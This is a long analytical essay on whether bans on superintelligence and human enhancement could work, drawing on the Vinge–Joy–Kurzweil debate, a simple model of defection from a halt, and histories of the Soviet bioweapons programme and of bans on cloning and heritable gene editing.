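# Whether superintelligence and human enhancement could be suppressed, and what an attempt would cost

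## The argument that a halt would fail or cost too much

Superintelligence usually means an AI system that surpasses humans in nearly all intellectual fields. Enhancement is the use of drugs, gene edits, implants or similar technologies to raise human capacities beyond their normal healthy level. Transhumanists hold that people may and should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and many welcome both developments. Since the 1990s, transhumanists and their critics have argued over whether societies could stop such technologies and what those societies would lose by trying.

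Neither side thinks the technologies are safe. Bostrom (2003), the philosopher who wrote version 2.1 of the *Transhumanist FAQ* for the World Transhumanist Association, defines transhumanism partly as a movement to improve the human condition through applied reason, especially by ending ageing and enlarging human capacities. His definition also includes the study of the dangers of the technologies that would make this possible. He lists a badly designed superintelligence among the possible causes of human extinction, and thinks it "unduly optimistic" to put the chance of an existential disaster, one that ends intelligent life or cripples it for good, below 20%. Transhumanists and their critics disagree about whether a halt, meaning any deliberate stop to research or use, would raise or lower that risk.

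### The argument from competition

The boldest case that a halt is hopeless comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He built on the mathematician I. J. Good's idea that a machine far better than every human at intellectual activities could also design better machines than humans can, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Vinge called this event "the Singularity" and argued that technological change would then be too fast for existing models of the world to hold. He named four routes to it: a superhumanly intelligent computer, a large network that becomes intelligent, interfaces that join people very closely to computers,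 and biological improvement of the human intellect. The last two are forms of human enhancement, which is one reason the debates over AI and enhancement overlap.

In "The Coming Technological Singularity" (1993), Vernor Vinge argues that deliberate prevention would fail: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He writes that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and feared it, because advances in automation bring such large economic, military or artistic advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thinks half measures would fail too, because rules strict enough to keep a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable, and competition would favour the more dangerous models. He does allow that the Singularity might never happen for technical reasons. Roger Penrose and John Searle had argued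 against the practicality of machine minds. At a workshop in 1992, most participants expected computers to match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case the machines of the day might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

This argument is clearly strong against a law in one country. It is weaker in the situation Vinge describes, where all governments are afraid at once, because the "someone else" must then be a government that cheats or a private group that can work in secret. He does not say which he has in mind. The difference matters because the number of such groups depends on how much money, equipment and skill the work takes. He also gives no historical case of a prohibition that failed in this way, and the only laws he mentions come from fiction. Although he thinks the event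 is inevitable, he leaves its form open. A page later he writes that people are "the initiators" and can still set the initial conditions, for instance by putting more effort into amplifying human intelligence alongside AI.

### Relinquishment and the replies to it

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed the opposite in Wired (2000). He called for "relinquishment", which meant deliberately giving up research in fields that are too dangerous. He named genetics, nanotechnology (the engineering of matter atom by atom) and robotics, in which he included machines more intelligent than people. Government laboratories had developed the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century, largely for military purposes, but companies were developing the new technologies for sale, and the ideas behind them, unlike uranium, "can be freely copied". Joy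 rejected two other remedies. He argued that emigration into space would leave most people behind and might carry the danger along, and that defensive shields would themselves be dangerous. For example, an artificial immune system against runaway nanomachines might attack the biosphere it was meant to protect.

As evidence that relinquishment can work, Joy cited the United States' unilateral and unconditional decision to abandon biological weapons, and the 1972 and 1993 treaties against biological and chemical weapons. He explained the American decision on the grounds that such weapons take enormous effort to create, but rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily. This answers the argument from competition, because a country that leads in developing an easily copied weapon also helps its enemies get it, and may be safer if it never starts. How strongly the example supports relinquishment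 depends on what the other parties to the 1972 treaty did, especially the Soviet Union.

Joy acknowledged in Wired that verification would be difficult, especially where forbidden work is hard to tell from legitimate work, and his three fields do not divide neatly into military and commercial parts. Inspectors would need a regime like the one for biological weapons "but on an unprecedented scale", covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Scientists would have to adopt a code of conduct and report colleagues who broke it. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom of action.

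The philosopher Max More replied in May 2000 with *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, written on behalf of the transhumanist Extropy Institute. He called relinquishment unworkable and unethical. He argued that six billion people would not agree to give up technologies that promised medical and material benefits as well as military strength. States had failed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect, so he saw no way to stop every company, government and hidden group from working on something less visible. He thought a partial halt would be worse than none, because it would disarm the responsible and leave powerful abilities to people "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He concluded that open societies should develop the technologies faster.

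More's ethical objection is first that delay would leave people suffering from diseases that the relinquished technologies might cure, and ageing and dying. But he also writes that relinquishment might be the wrong choice even if it improved the odds of survival, because he values knowledge and progress above survival alone. The record of past bans could not settle that part of the dispute. He also states that relinquishment would in practice bring authoritarian control and still fail, but leaves the argument for another occasion. In the Extropy Institute essay, he instead lists methods that he says opponents of knowledge have used throughout history, such as burning books and putting science under state control.

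In *Promise + Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) conceded much more. He had helped bring these dangers to Joy's attention, and he often defended Joy against critics who thought them far-fetched, but he objected to the breadth of Joy's proposal. He argued that nobody can give up nanotechnology as a whole, because it results from a trend towards miniaturisation in all of technology, which many projects pursue for different ends. For a firm or nation to try would be "economic suicide". He thought that abandoning broad areas would also push them underground, where work would continue without ethics or regulation and the least responsible practitioners, such as terrorists, would have a monopoly on the expertise.

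Kurzweil accepted narrow bans, which he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. Nanotechnologists, for instance, would forgo any device that can copy itself in a natural environment, or would make each device fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server. He also wanted regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance, though such surveillance is part of what makes people fear bans. *What is the Good of Transhumanism?* (Rubin 2008) recounts that in 2005 he and Joy even wrote a joint editorial against the decision to publish the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. His prediction that a ban would drive research underground is the least supported part of his argument, since he cites no field in which this has happened. The one test case he describes is the computer virus, where defences have kept the damage below a tenth of one per cent of the benefit of computers and networks.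 This is evidence that defences can work, but it has no bearing on what happens to research after a ban.

In question 3.4 of the FAQ, Bostrom considers whether societies should ban technologies as dangerous as these. He reports that many replies to Joy "pointed out" that there is no realistic prospect of a worldwide ban, that the benefits are enormous, and that the poorest people may accept more risk for developments that could improve their condition. By his account, they also pointed out that a ban may increase the dangers, because it would delay protective uses and weaken those who comply relative to less scrupulous groups who defy it. His phrase "pointed out" suggests that he agrees. He claims less than More or Kurzweil, though. He doesn't mention repression or research going underground there, and he doesn't call anything inevitable.

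Bostrom prefers "differential technological development", which means slowing harmful technologies and speeding up protective ones. He counts superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting, since it might help against other dangers. He says technologies with decisive military uses should advance faster in responsible countries "unless they can be verifiably banned", and notes that better surveillance or a change in international relations could make it possible to verify a ban that can't be verified today. Once AI approaches human ability, he would also have people "prevent unfriendly or unreliable AI systems", which is selective suppression and would need somebody to detect and stop such systems.

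Version 3.0 of the FAQ, which appears in Humanity+'s *What is Transhumanism?*, gives the same answer. Elsewhere, however, it says that if civilisation continues to prosper, it is "almost inevitable" that humans will sooner or later have the option of becoming posthuman, with capacities far beyond those of anyone alive now. It adds that many people will then take up the option "unless forcibly prevented", which allows that force might work.

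### Inevitable, or hard to suppress

Much of the dispute confuses the claim that a technology is inevitable with the claim that it is hard to suppress. The first means that no effort could stop it, however wide the agreement and however large the budget, while the second means that a halt would need unusual effort and might not last. Vinge asserts inevitability, whereas "no realistic prospect of a worldwide ban" is a judgement about difficulty. If many actors had gone without even one technology for a long time, though they could have had it and had strong reasons to want it, that would be strong evidence against a general rule of inevitability but hardly any evidence against the view that suppression is difficult. The distinction also affects what a delay is worth. Someone who thinks superintelligence is inevitable will see twenty years without it as a postponement, though even a postponement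 gives people time to prepare defences.

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2009) gives the most careful statement of the idea behind inevitability, the "technological completion conjecture". It holds that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively stop, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, where "possible" means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. Bostrom thinks the order of research matters little in the long run, because a capability that nobody prioritises will still arrive, either by an indirect route or because general progress in instruments and understanding makes the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

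The conjecture's condition concerns science as a whole, so a ban on one line of research still satisfies it. If the conjecture is true, such a ban only delays the capability. The conjecture gives no date, so the delay could be ten years or a thousand. Bostrom also stresses that obtaining a capability is different from using it. He names two ways in which the conjecture could be false. Some capability might stay out of reach however long people tried, or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though research in general continued. A permanent and successful ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second. The conjecture therefore can't be used to prove that such a ban would fail, because accepting it means already assuming so. It is more useful as a warning that a halt that is easy to maintain at first may be much harder to maintain decades later,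 because general progress makes a ban easier to break.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) examines how writers argue that AI is inevitable. It calls those who expect AI to remake society "transformationalists", and distinguishes strong ones, who regard the outcome as certain, from weak ones, who regard it as probable. Vinge is a strong transformationalist, while Bostrom is a weak one because he makes the outcome depend on conditions he considers likely but not guaranteed. Kurzweil argues for the strong position with a "law of accelerating returns", which holds that each technology grows fast and then levels off, but the next one builds on it and grows more steeply, so the whole series keeps accelerating. He extends the series back to the Big Bang.

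According to Fisher and Severini, anyone who holds the strong position must be sure that intelligence outside biology is feasible and that people could recognise it, that the historical process will stay much the same over the long term, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. They doubt that anyone can be sure of all this, and on growth they cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years. These doubts concern whether artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people across a range of tasks) would arrive if everyone were free to pursue it, not whether a law could stop people from pursuing it.

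Vinge first declared the Singularity inevitable in print in 1983, but the political scientists Fisher and Severini note that he added competition to his argument only in 1993. They think the belief that artificial general intelligence is inevitable helps to make it so, because states and companies that expect it feel great pressure to be first. If it does become inevitable, they argue, that will be "in large part" because enough powerful competitors believed it was. This is plausible, although they do not measure how much of the race comes from this belief and how much from ordinary profit. To the extent that they are right, persuading competitors that it is not inevitable would be one way to slow the race.

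### The case that restraint has worked

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, disagrees with Vinge and holds that societies have often declined or delayed valuable technologies. If she is right, competitive advantage does not guarantee that someone will develop a technology, and Vinge's central premise fails as a general rule. Such cases are evidence of restraint only if the people who left a technology alone could have had it and stood to gain from it, since a technology that did not work or was not worth building would have gone undeveloped anyway. However, a list of examples from memory will probably contain too few cases of successful restraint, because a failed ban leaves a visible product, while a technology that nobody built leaves few traces.

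Rubin, a critic of transhumanism, reaches a similar position by examining the argument's logic. He grants that the arms-race argument is powerful and that no one can ignore it in practice, but he writes that it shows only that restraint is difficult, not that it is impossible or undesirable. He adds that if the argument proves anything, it proves too much. He cites the editorial on the influenza genome as an example, since Kurzweil himself evidently thought some knowledge was better withheld even though others might find it. There are also options between a total ban and total freedom. Researchers can be free to work but not to publish every result, and a product can be sold with restrictions. In his view, restraint becomes more plausible as more parties agree to it and as legal or social enforcement improves.

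More had used nuclear weapons as his example of failure, but Rubin draws the opposite lesson from them. He observes that efforts against proliferation have not entirely succeeded, but that this has not produced a powerful constituency for posting bomb designs on the Web and selling the materials freely. More asks whether anyone evaded the controls, while Rubin asks whether control is better than no control. Which standard is appropriate depends on how much harm one failure does. If a few clinics break a ban on some enhancement, the harm is limited, and the ban can still succeed in the way that ordinary criminal laws do. But if Vinge and Good are right about the intelligence explosion, a single violation may be enough to defeat a ban on superintelligence.

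### Four claims and the evidence for them

The case against a halt rests on four claims that evidence can support or weaken. The claim of difficulty is that too many capable actors (states, firms, laboratories or people able to develop the technology if no one prevents them) have too much to gain for a halt to hold. Cases in which an actor broke a widely accepted halt and got what it wanted would support this claim, while long periods in which capable actors had a motive to break a halt but held back would count against it.

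The claim of repression is that a lasting halt would need surveillance and coercion that a free society ought not to accept. Joy conceded part of this in advance, and Bostrom later considered surveillance of whole populations as a protection against dangerous technologies. A halt would support the claim if it held only while the authorities watched private life, censored research or imprisoned people, and failed when they relaxed. A halt that held through the refusal of grants and licences, or through professional norms, would count against it. Kurzweil's alternative to a broad ban also includes police surveillance, so a fair comparison must consider how much more of it a halt would require.

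The objections that a halt would fail and that it would be repressive need to be tested on the same case. Stricter enforcement makes violations rarer and restricts liberty more, so a critic who is free to switch between the objections can explain any outcome by calling a ban too weak if people evade it and too harsh if they don't. A halt that was both mild and effective would count against both objections.

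Hidden laboratories or black markets would support Kurzweil's claim about underground research if they continued the forbidden work less safely and at close to its former scale. The claim would be weaker if the work stopped, shrank, or moved openly to a country where it was legal. Such a move can defeat a national ban, but a foreign clinic that advertises is not underground and may well have its own regulator. There is also reason to doubt that hidden work would continue unimpeded, because a group in hiding cannot recruit or publish freely and has to explain its purchases.

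The last argument is lost leadership, the claim that restraint by democracies hands the lead to less democratic states. In the AI debate of 2026, this usually means China. A case supports the claim only if a restriction caused a democracy's position in a field to decline and a less democratic state took its place. The claim fails in a given case if other democracies took the lead, or if the rival also held back or was too far behind to benefit. The older texts are less precise. Bostrom writes of "less scrupulous groups" and of countries "we regard as responsible", and neither phrase distinguishes democracies from their rivals.

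### A simple model of defection

A halt is much less likely to last when many actors could break it. An actor defects if it pursues a halted technology after promising to refrain, or when others expected it to refrain. Suppose that there are n capable actors and that each defects in any given year with probability p, independently of the rest. Each actor then refrains in a given year with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all n refrain for T years is (1 − p)^(nT). Over twenty years the results are as follows.

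| Capable actors | Chance that none defects, p = 1% | Chance that none defects, p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 98% |
| 5 | 37% | 90% |
| 20 | 1.8% | 67% |
| 100 | about 2 in a billion | 14% |

If each actor independently has a 1% chance of defecting each year, the average wait for the first defection is about twenty years with five actors and about a year and a half with a hundred. For a hundred actors to have even odds of going twenty years without a defection, each actor's yearly chance would have to be about one in 2,900. Both probabilities are illustrations, and nobody has measured the real one for superintelligence or for any enhancement. A confident forecast that a halt must fail, or that it would hold, therefore depends on an unmeasured probability and is extremely sensitive to its value.

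Because n and T enter only as a product, halving the number of capable actors helps as much as halving the number of years the halt must last. This makes a chokepoint attractive, meaning a scarce input, such as advanced chips, through which governments can monitor a technology or deny it to others. Joy's remark that ideas can be freely copied expresses, in effect, a fear that n will be large. The completion conjecture also suggests that n and p both rise as general knowledge grows. If so, a model that holds them constant overestimates the chance that a long halt would succeed.

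In other respects the model overstates the risk. It treats p as fixed, but deterrence can lower it, because an actor that expects sanctions or retaliation has less reason to defect. So does an actor that expects little gain, as in Joy's account of biological weapons. The model also treats every attempt as a success. Many attempts would fail for technical reasons, and inspectors might detect and stop others in time, which is easier when the work takes years and needs large facilities. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, the chance of a successful defection is a tenth of p. For a hundred actors and a p of 1%, the chance of twenty years without a successful defection then rises from two in a billion to about 14%.

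The least realistic assumption is that actors decide independently. Imitation doesn't change the chance that someone defects first, but it strongly affects what follows, because a halt could survive a defection that others punished but would end if they copied it. Shared influences also affect the chance of a first defection. If a hundred actors always decided alike, they would behave as a single actor, and with p at 1% the chance of twenty years without defection would be 82%. But shared influences can also work against a halt. A common conviction that the race is unavoidable, of the kind Fisher and Severini describe, would raise p for every actor at once.

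## The Soviet biological weapons programme after the 1972 ban

Joy's main example of successful relinquishment was the American decision to give up biological weapons, which use disease-causing organisms or toxins against people, animals or crops. President Richard Nixon announced the end of the offensive programme on 25 November 1969. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes what followed. It summarises the long history that Leitenberg and the weapons expert Raymond Zilinskas published in 2012.

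Britain, which had also given up its programme, proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Earlier negotiators had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. The two governments removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Under Article I, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective justification. The ban depends on the purpose of the work, so it covers organisms that did not exist in 1972, but the same laboratory can be lawful or unlawful depending on what its directors intend. The treaty gave nobody the right to carry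 out inspections. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

### Expansion behind a civilian front

The Soviet Union had run a biological weapons programme since 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before the ban was signed, the Central Committee under Leonid Brezhnev approved a massive expansion to apply the new techniques of molecular genetics to weapons. In April 1974 the government created Biopreparat, an organisation that officially did civilian biotechnology. It employed 30,000 to 40,000 people and included five major research institutes with military aims and factories that could make either civilian or military products. According to the Federation of American Scientists, between 1,000 and 2,000 of its scientists were experts on deadly pathogens.

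Biopreparat was one of four main parts of the programme. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran the others. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in all, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready to begin large-scale production if the leadership expected a major war. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, no other nation has run a programme this large or sophisticated.

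American research helped the Soviet effort, much as Joy's account of easily copied weapons would predict. Leitenberg found that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed something already discernible in the American programme before 1969. He also found that the Pentagon had carelessly published technical reports, which Soviet agencies apparently copied. The United States stopped too late to withdraw what it had revealed, and its example did not persuade the Soviet leadership to stop.

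American deception may also have played a part. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological weapons, and after November 1969 a double agent told it that the United States was secretly continuing an offensive programme. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas thought the deception might have led to a large expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. In 2014, after recounting his interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. The Central Committee papers he obtained never mention it, but they date from 1986 to 1992 and are therefore weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. If Soviet leaders did believe the story, inspections might have helped the United States, which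 was complying but had no good way to prove that it had stopped.

### Sverdlovsk and the defectors

In April and May 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American agencies suspected an accident at a military microbiology facility in the city, but outside scientists could not investigate there until after the Soviet Union collapsed.

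Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, led a team that visited the city in 1992 and 1993 and published its findings as *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). The team interviewed survivors and relatives of the dead and mapped where the victims had lived and worked. Most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Further south, livestock had died of anthrax along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction shortly before the first people fell ill. Bad meat would have made people ill wherever it was sold, so the team concluded that anthrax had escaped from the facility through the air.

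The evidence had been in the city's cemeteries and records since 1979, but independent scientists took about fourteen years to collect it. The United States formally accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty in January 1984, but Western governments had little idea of the programme's extent until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed an effort ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated. Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior Biopreparat official later known as Ken Alibek, defected to the United States in 1992 and gave many more details.

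Exposure did not end the programme at once. American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government about it up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev responded with repeated denials, though Politburo documents show that he knew about the programme. His successor in Moscow, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that it had existed and promised to abolish it, but he kept on the officials who had run it. In September 1992 Russia agreed to open its military biological facilities to the Americans and British. Leitenberg writes that Russian negotiators gradually undermined the talks from 1993 until they ended in 1996. Western aid opened the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites and converted them to civilian work, but the three main military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders.

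### What made concealment possible

The Soviet programme is weak evidence for Kurzweil's prediction that a broad ban would push research underground. It was enormous and illegal, but it had already been secret for decades before the ban. At most, the treaty changed how the government hid the programme, since it created Biopreparat's civilian front only after signing. In the United States, where the ban took effect, nobody has found a hidden offensive programme. Leitenberg notes that Soviet intelligence never found one either.

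The programme also had the advantages of state backing. Biopreparat had a state budget and could recruit graduates openly for what seemed to be civilian jobs. The government owned Biopreparat's suppliers and controlled the press, and a scientist who talked to foreigners risked prison. Each site had an innocent explanation for its equipment, which had civilian as well as military uses. The treaty did not mention research, so the programme had a further excuse for anything short of production. A terrorist group, the kind of practitioner Kurzweil had in mind, would have had almost none of these advantages, so Biopreparat is poor evidence about what private groups could do under a ban.

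The Soviet programme is much better evidence for the narrower claim that a ban without verification favours closed states. In a democracy, journalists, legislators and disaffected officials do some of an inspector's work even when a treaty provides for no inspections. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*, which argues the Russian case, lists three classified projects in which the United States reproduced parts of a weapons programme, officially for defence, and which it left out of its yearly declarations under the treaty. The list comes from a 2006 report by the Arms Control Association, a private group in Washington. No group in Moscow could have published a similar report on Biopreparat in 1980.

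Secrecy probably made the work more dangerous for people nearby. A government that had acknowledged the Sverdlovsk laboratory would have had less reason to give the public a false explanation of the deaths. The accident does not prove that the ban caused the leak, because a legal weapons laboratory could have had the same one.

The ban hardly restricted liberty. It did not require states to monitor private citizens or admit foreign inspectors, which is a large part of why the Soviet Union could cheat. A stricter treaty would have opened defence sites and perhaps pharmaceutical plants to inspection, which is intrusive but far less so than surveillance of whole populations.

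### What the Soviet Union gained

The claim that democracies lose their lead to less democratic states when they restrain themselves fits this case better than most. The United States gave up its biological weapons, and the Soviet Union went on to build the largest programme in history. Measured by who had more biological weapons, the United States lost its lead.

It is much less clear whether the Soviet Union could have used these weapons. Its delivery systems could not reach any part of the continental United States except Alaska, and Leitenberg found no evidence for the reported intercontinental missile warhead. The likely targets were Europe, NATO forces and China. In 1990 the stockpile still consisted of older strains, although the expansion had aimed to produce genetically engineered ones. The United States also kept a nuclear arsenal large enough to retaliate against any attack without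 biological weapons. Nor could the Soviet Union use its biological weapons to deter or threaten anyone while it denied having them.

This evidence is limited because NATO and the Warsaw Pact never fought. Nobody knows what the stocks would have done in a European war, where civilians and troops had little protection against them. The programme may still have given the Soviet Union a real advantage, even if it would have mattered only in a war, and a NATO planner who knew of it in 1985 would have had good reason to worry.

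The Soviet Union's lead in biological weapons did not give it a lead in biology as a whole. The convention allowed civilian work, and in the same years American universities and companies built the modern biotechnology industry. After 1991 more than half of Biopreparat's scientific staff left, many for Western laboratories that the Federation of American Scientists describes as more sophisticated. A country that gave up a technology with large civilian uses would not have that civilian work to keep it from falling behind.

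### How far the norm has held

The convention now has 189 parties, and only eight states remain outside it: Chad, Djibouti, Egypt, Eritrea, Haiti, Israel, Somalia and Syria. No government says it has biological weapons or wants them. Apart from the Soviet Union, the best-known violator is Iraq under Saddam Hussein. Even the Russian International Affairs Council, which thinks the treaty's mechanisms are badly deficient, credits it with creating such a stigma that no state could openly declare a programme.

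This is a substantial record of restraint, because many of these states have had the scientists and factories to make biological weapons. It is harder to judge how much of that restraint the treaty caused. Biological weapons are difficult to control and can harm the side that uses them, and states with nuclear weapons already have a more reliable weapon. Some governments would have gone without biological weapons even if there had been no treaty. The record is therefore good evidence that a halt can last when the technology offers modest military gains, but weaker evidence about technologies that nearly every state wants.

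A rough calculation shows why people can disagree about this record. If forty parties could have built such weapons and four did so within fifty years, that is four violations in 2,000 state-years, or a yearly chance of about 0.2% for each state. Nine in ten capable states complied, which Rubin would count as a success. But at that rate, the chance that all forty would go twenty years without a violation is only about 20%. The figures of forty and four are assumptions, and undiscovered programmes would make the true rate higher. The world survived the violations that occurred, so Rubin's more lenient standard seems fair here.

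### Accusations and negotiations in 2025 and 2026

The dispute over Russia's programme continues. In its April compliance report, the U.S. State Department (2025) assesses that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" and absorbed the Soviet effort instead of dismantling it. Its public evidence includes the expensive renovation of a military institute at Sergiyev Posad that once worked on weaponising viruses, and a Russian law that makes it a crime to disclose information about the old programme. This evidence shows secrecy and capacity, but outsiders cannot tell from it what the scientists are doing. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that there was no way of knowing whether the closed laboratories still did offensive work.

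The State Department also finds North Korea in violation of the ban and has concerns about Iran, where it concedes that it has trouble telling some permitted health research and drug production from prohibited work. Inspectors of AI research might face a similar difficulty. According to the Washington Times (2025), the department also found that nobody has verified that China dismantled the offensive programme it ran from the early 1950s to at least the late 1980s.

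In 2022 Russia took its own complaint, about American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, to the Security Council. Only Russia and China voted for its resolution, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and ten members abstained. RFE/RL's *US Releases Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine* reports that in June 2026 the office of the US Director of National Intelligence released material on American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries. Russia's defence ministry said the documents supported its charges, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). Funding a laboratory that studies dangerous pathogens is not a violation, however, because the treaty permits such work for peaceful purposes. The Russian International Affairs Council calls the legal and factual status of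 the activities an open question.

Inspections might settle some of these quarrels, but states have never agreed on them. They came closest in 2001, when the Bush administration rejected the proposed system after seven years of negotiation, according to Responsible Statecraft. The Russian council says the administration cited national security and the commercial secrets of American drug companies. That refusal by a democracy has left the treaty without inspectors since then, although open states have the most to gain from inspecting closed ones.

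Talks resumed after 2022, when the parties set up a working group whose subjects include compliance and verification. The group did not finish in 2025 as hoped, and its December session ended without a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). In September 2025 President Trump told the UN that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system" (quoted in Fluegel 2025). This seemed to reverse more than two decades of American opposition. But the White House published no plan to go with the speech, as The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* points out.

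The session of August 2026 produced only a brief procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that delegates made progress on a body to review new science but remained divided over controls on the transfer of biological materials and technology. The parties learn about one another mainly through yearly declarations that nobody checks. The Russian council counted a record 122 states submitting one in 2025 and 100 in 2026. The working group has five negotiating days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, to finish its recommendations for the review conference in 2027.

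## Bans on human cloning and on editing the genes of future children

A fertility clinic with skilled embryologists could attempt to clone a person or edit a child's genes, and its customers would be private couples, whereas only a state could have run a weapons programme the size of the Soviet one. If the survival of a halt depends largely on how many actors could break it, these bans ought to be fragile.

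Reproductive cloning produces a baby with the same nuclear DNA as an existing person. Germline editing changes the DNA of an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, and descendants can inherit the change. Many laboratories edit embryos they never intend to transfer to a womb, so lawyers use "heritable editing" for editing that is meant to lead to a birth. Somatic editing, which changes the DNA in a patient's non-reproductive cells, is legal and already in medical use.

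### Cloning since Dolly

In February 1997 the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that it had cloned a sheep from an adult ewe's udder cell. Its scientists removed the DNA from an unfertilised egg, fused the egg with the udder cell and let the result develop. They did this 277 times, which produced 29 embryos fit to transfer and one lamb, Dolly.

Governments reacted quickly. President Clinton barred federal money for human cloning in March 1997, the Council of Europe opened a protocol against it for signature in January 1998, and Britain made it a crime in 2001, with a maximum sentence of ten years. Hardly any government defended the cloning of babies, but a worldwide treaty failed because negotiators at the United Nations could not agree whether it should also forbid cloning embryos for research. The General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead in 2005. The same disagreement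 divided the US Congress. The House of Representatives passed broad bans in 2001 and 2003 but the Senate did not, so the United States still has no federal statute against cloning a person. Several states have their own bans, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medical products, claims authority over any attempt.

Nobody has produced a verified human clone. In December 2002 Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned girl, but it never let independent scientists test her DNA. A clone's nuclear DNA matches the donor's, so a clinic that wanted fame could easily prove its success with such a test. The absence of proof is therefore fairly good evidence that no such clinic has succeeded, but weaker evidence that no family has had a clone in secret.

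The law explains only part of this. Cloning works badly in animals close to humans. In 2018 scientists in Shanghai reported the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly the sheep. They transferred 79 embryos made with fetal cells to 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy infants. With adult cells, they needed 42 surrogates for two live births, and both infants soon died. Few doctors would put women through that, even if it were legal. Demand is also weak, since infertile couples can already use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) and donated eggs or sperm. Cloning has become a business where there are buyers and failures harm only animals, with companies cloning pet dogs for about $50,000.

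The United States is a partial test, because it has no federal statute against cloning a child and people there have not cloned one. That suggests danger and weak demand were the main deterrents, at least at first. The law probably matters more now. In 2013 scientists in Oregon derived stem cells from cloned human embryos, and a few years later a Chinese team tested a gene-editing technique on cloned embryos, as the law professor Kerry Macintosh notes in *Enhanced Beings*. Anyone with such an embryo could try to transfer it to a uterus, and a prison sentence or the loss of a medical licence is a good reason not to. But the record does not show how much each of these causes contributed. It also does little to weaken Vinge's argument, which was about technologies that give their owners a large advantage, because a cloned baby gives nobody an advantage over a competitor.

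### The laws on heritable editing

Demand for editing could be much stronger than for cloning, because parents might use editing to spare a child from disease or, eventually, to give the child abilities that other children lack. The usual tool is CRISPR, which scientists adapted for gene editing in 2012. A short guide molecule leads an enzyme to a chosen stretch of DNA. The enzyme cuts the DNA, and the cell repairs the cut, sometimes by copying a new sequence that the scientist supplied.

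Chinese researchers published the first use of CRISPR on human embryos in 2015, with embryos that could not have become babies. Macintosh reports that CRISPR cut the target gene in 28 of the 54 surviving embryos tested, and that only four took up the new DNA. All four were mosaics, meaning that only some of their cells carried the new DNA. CRISPR also sometimes cut in the wrong place.

By 2020, most countries with a relevant policy prohibited using a gene-edited embryo to create a child. Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues surveyed 106 countries for *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (2020) and found relevant policy documents in 96. Seventy countries prohibited heritable editing outright and another five prohibited it with possible exceptions, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*. The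 remaining 31 were silent or unclear, and none explicitly permitted it. Fewer countries prohibited laboratory editing that leads to no pregnancy. Of the 96 with policy documents, 11 explicitly permitted it, 23 prohibited it (four of them with exceptions), six had unclear policies and 56 had none.

Two of the survey's authors were on the staff of the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, but the data were published for others to check. A more serious limit is that the count includes guidelines and professional codes as well as criminal statutes, so a country can be among the seventy even if a violator would face no specific penalty there. Replying to a critic in *Response to Levrier*, Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) explained that they had classified the texts as they stood, without speculating about how courts or legislatures might later change them.

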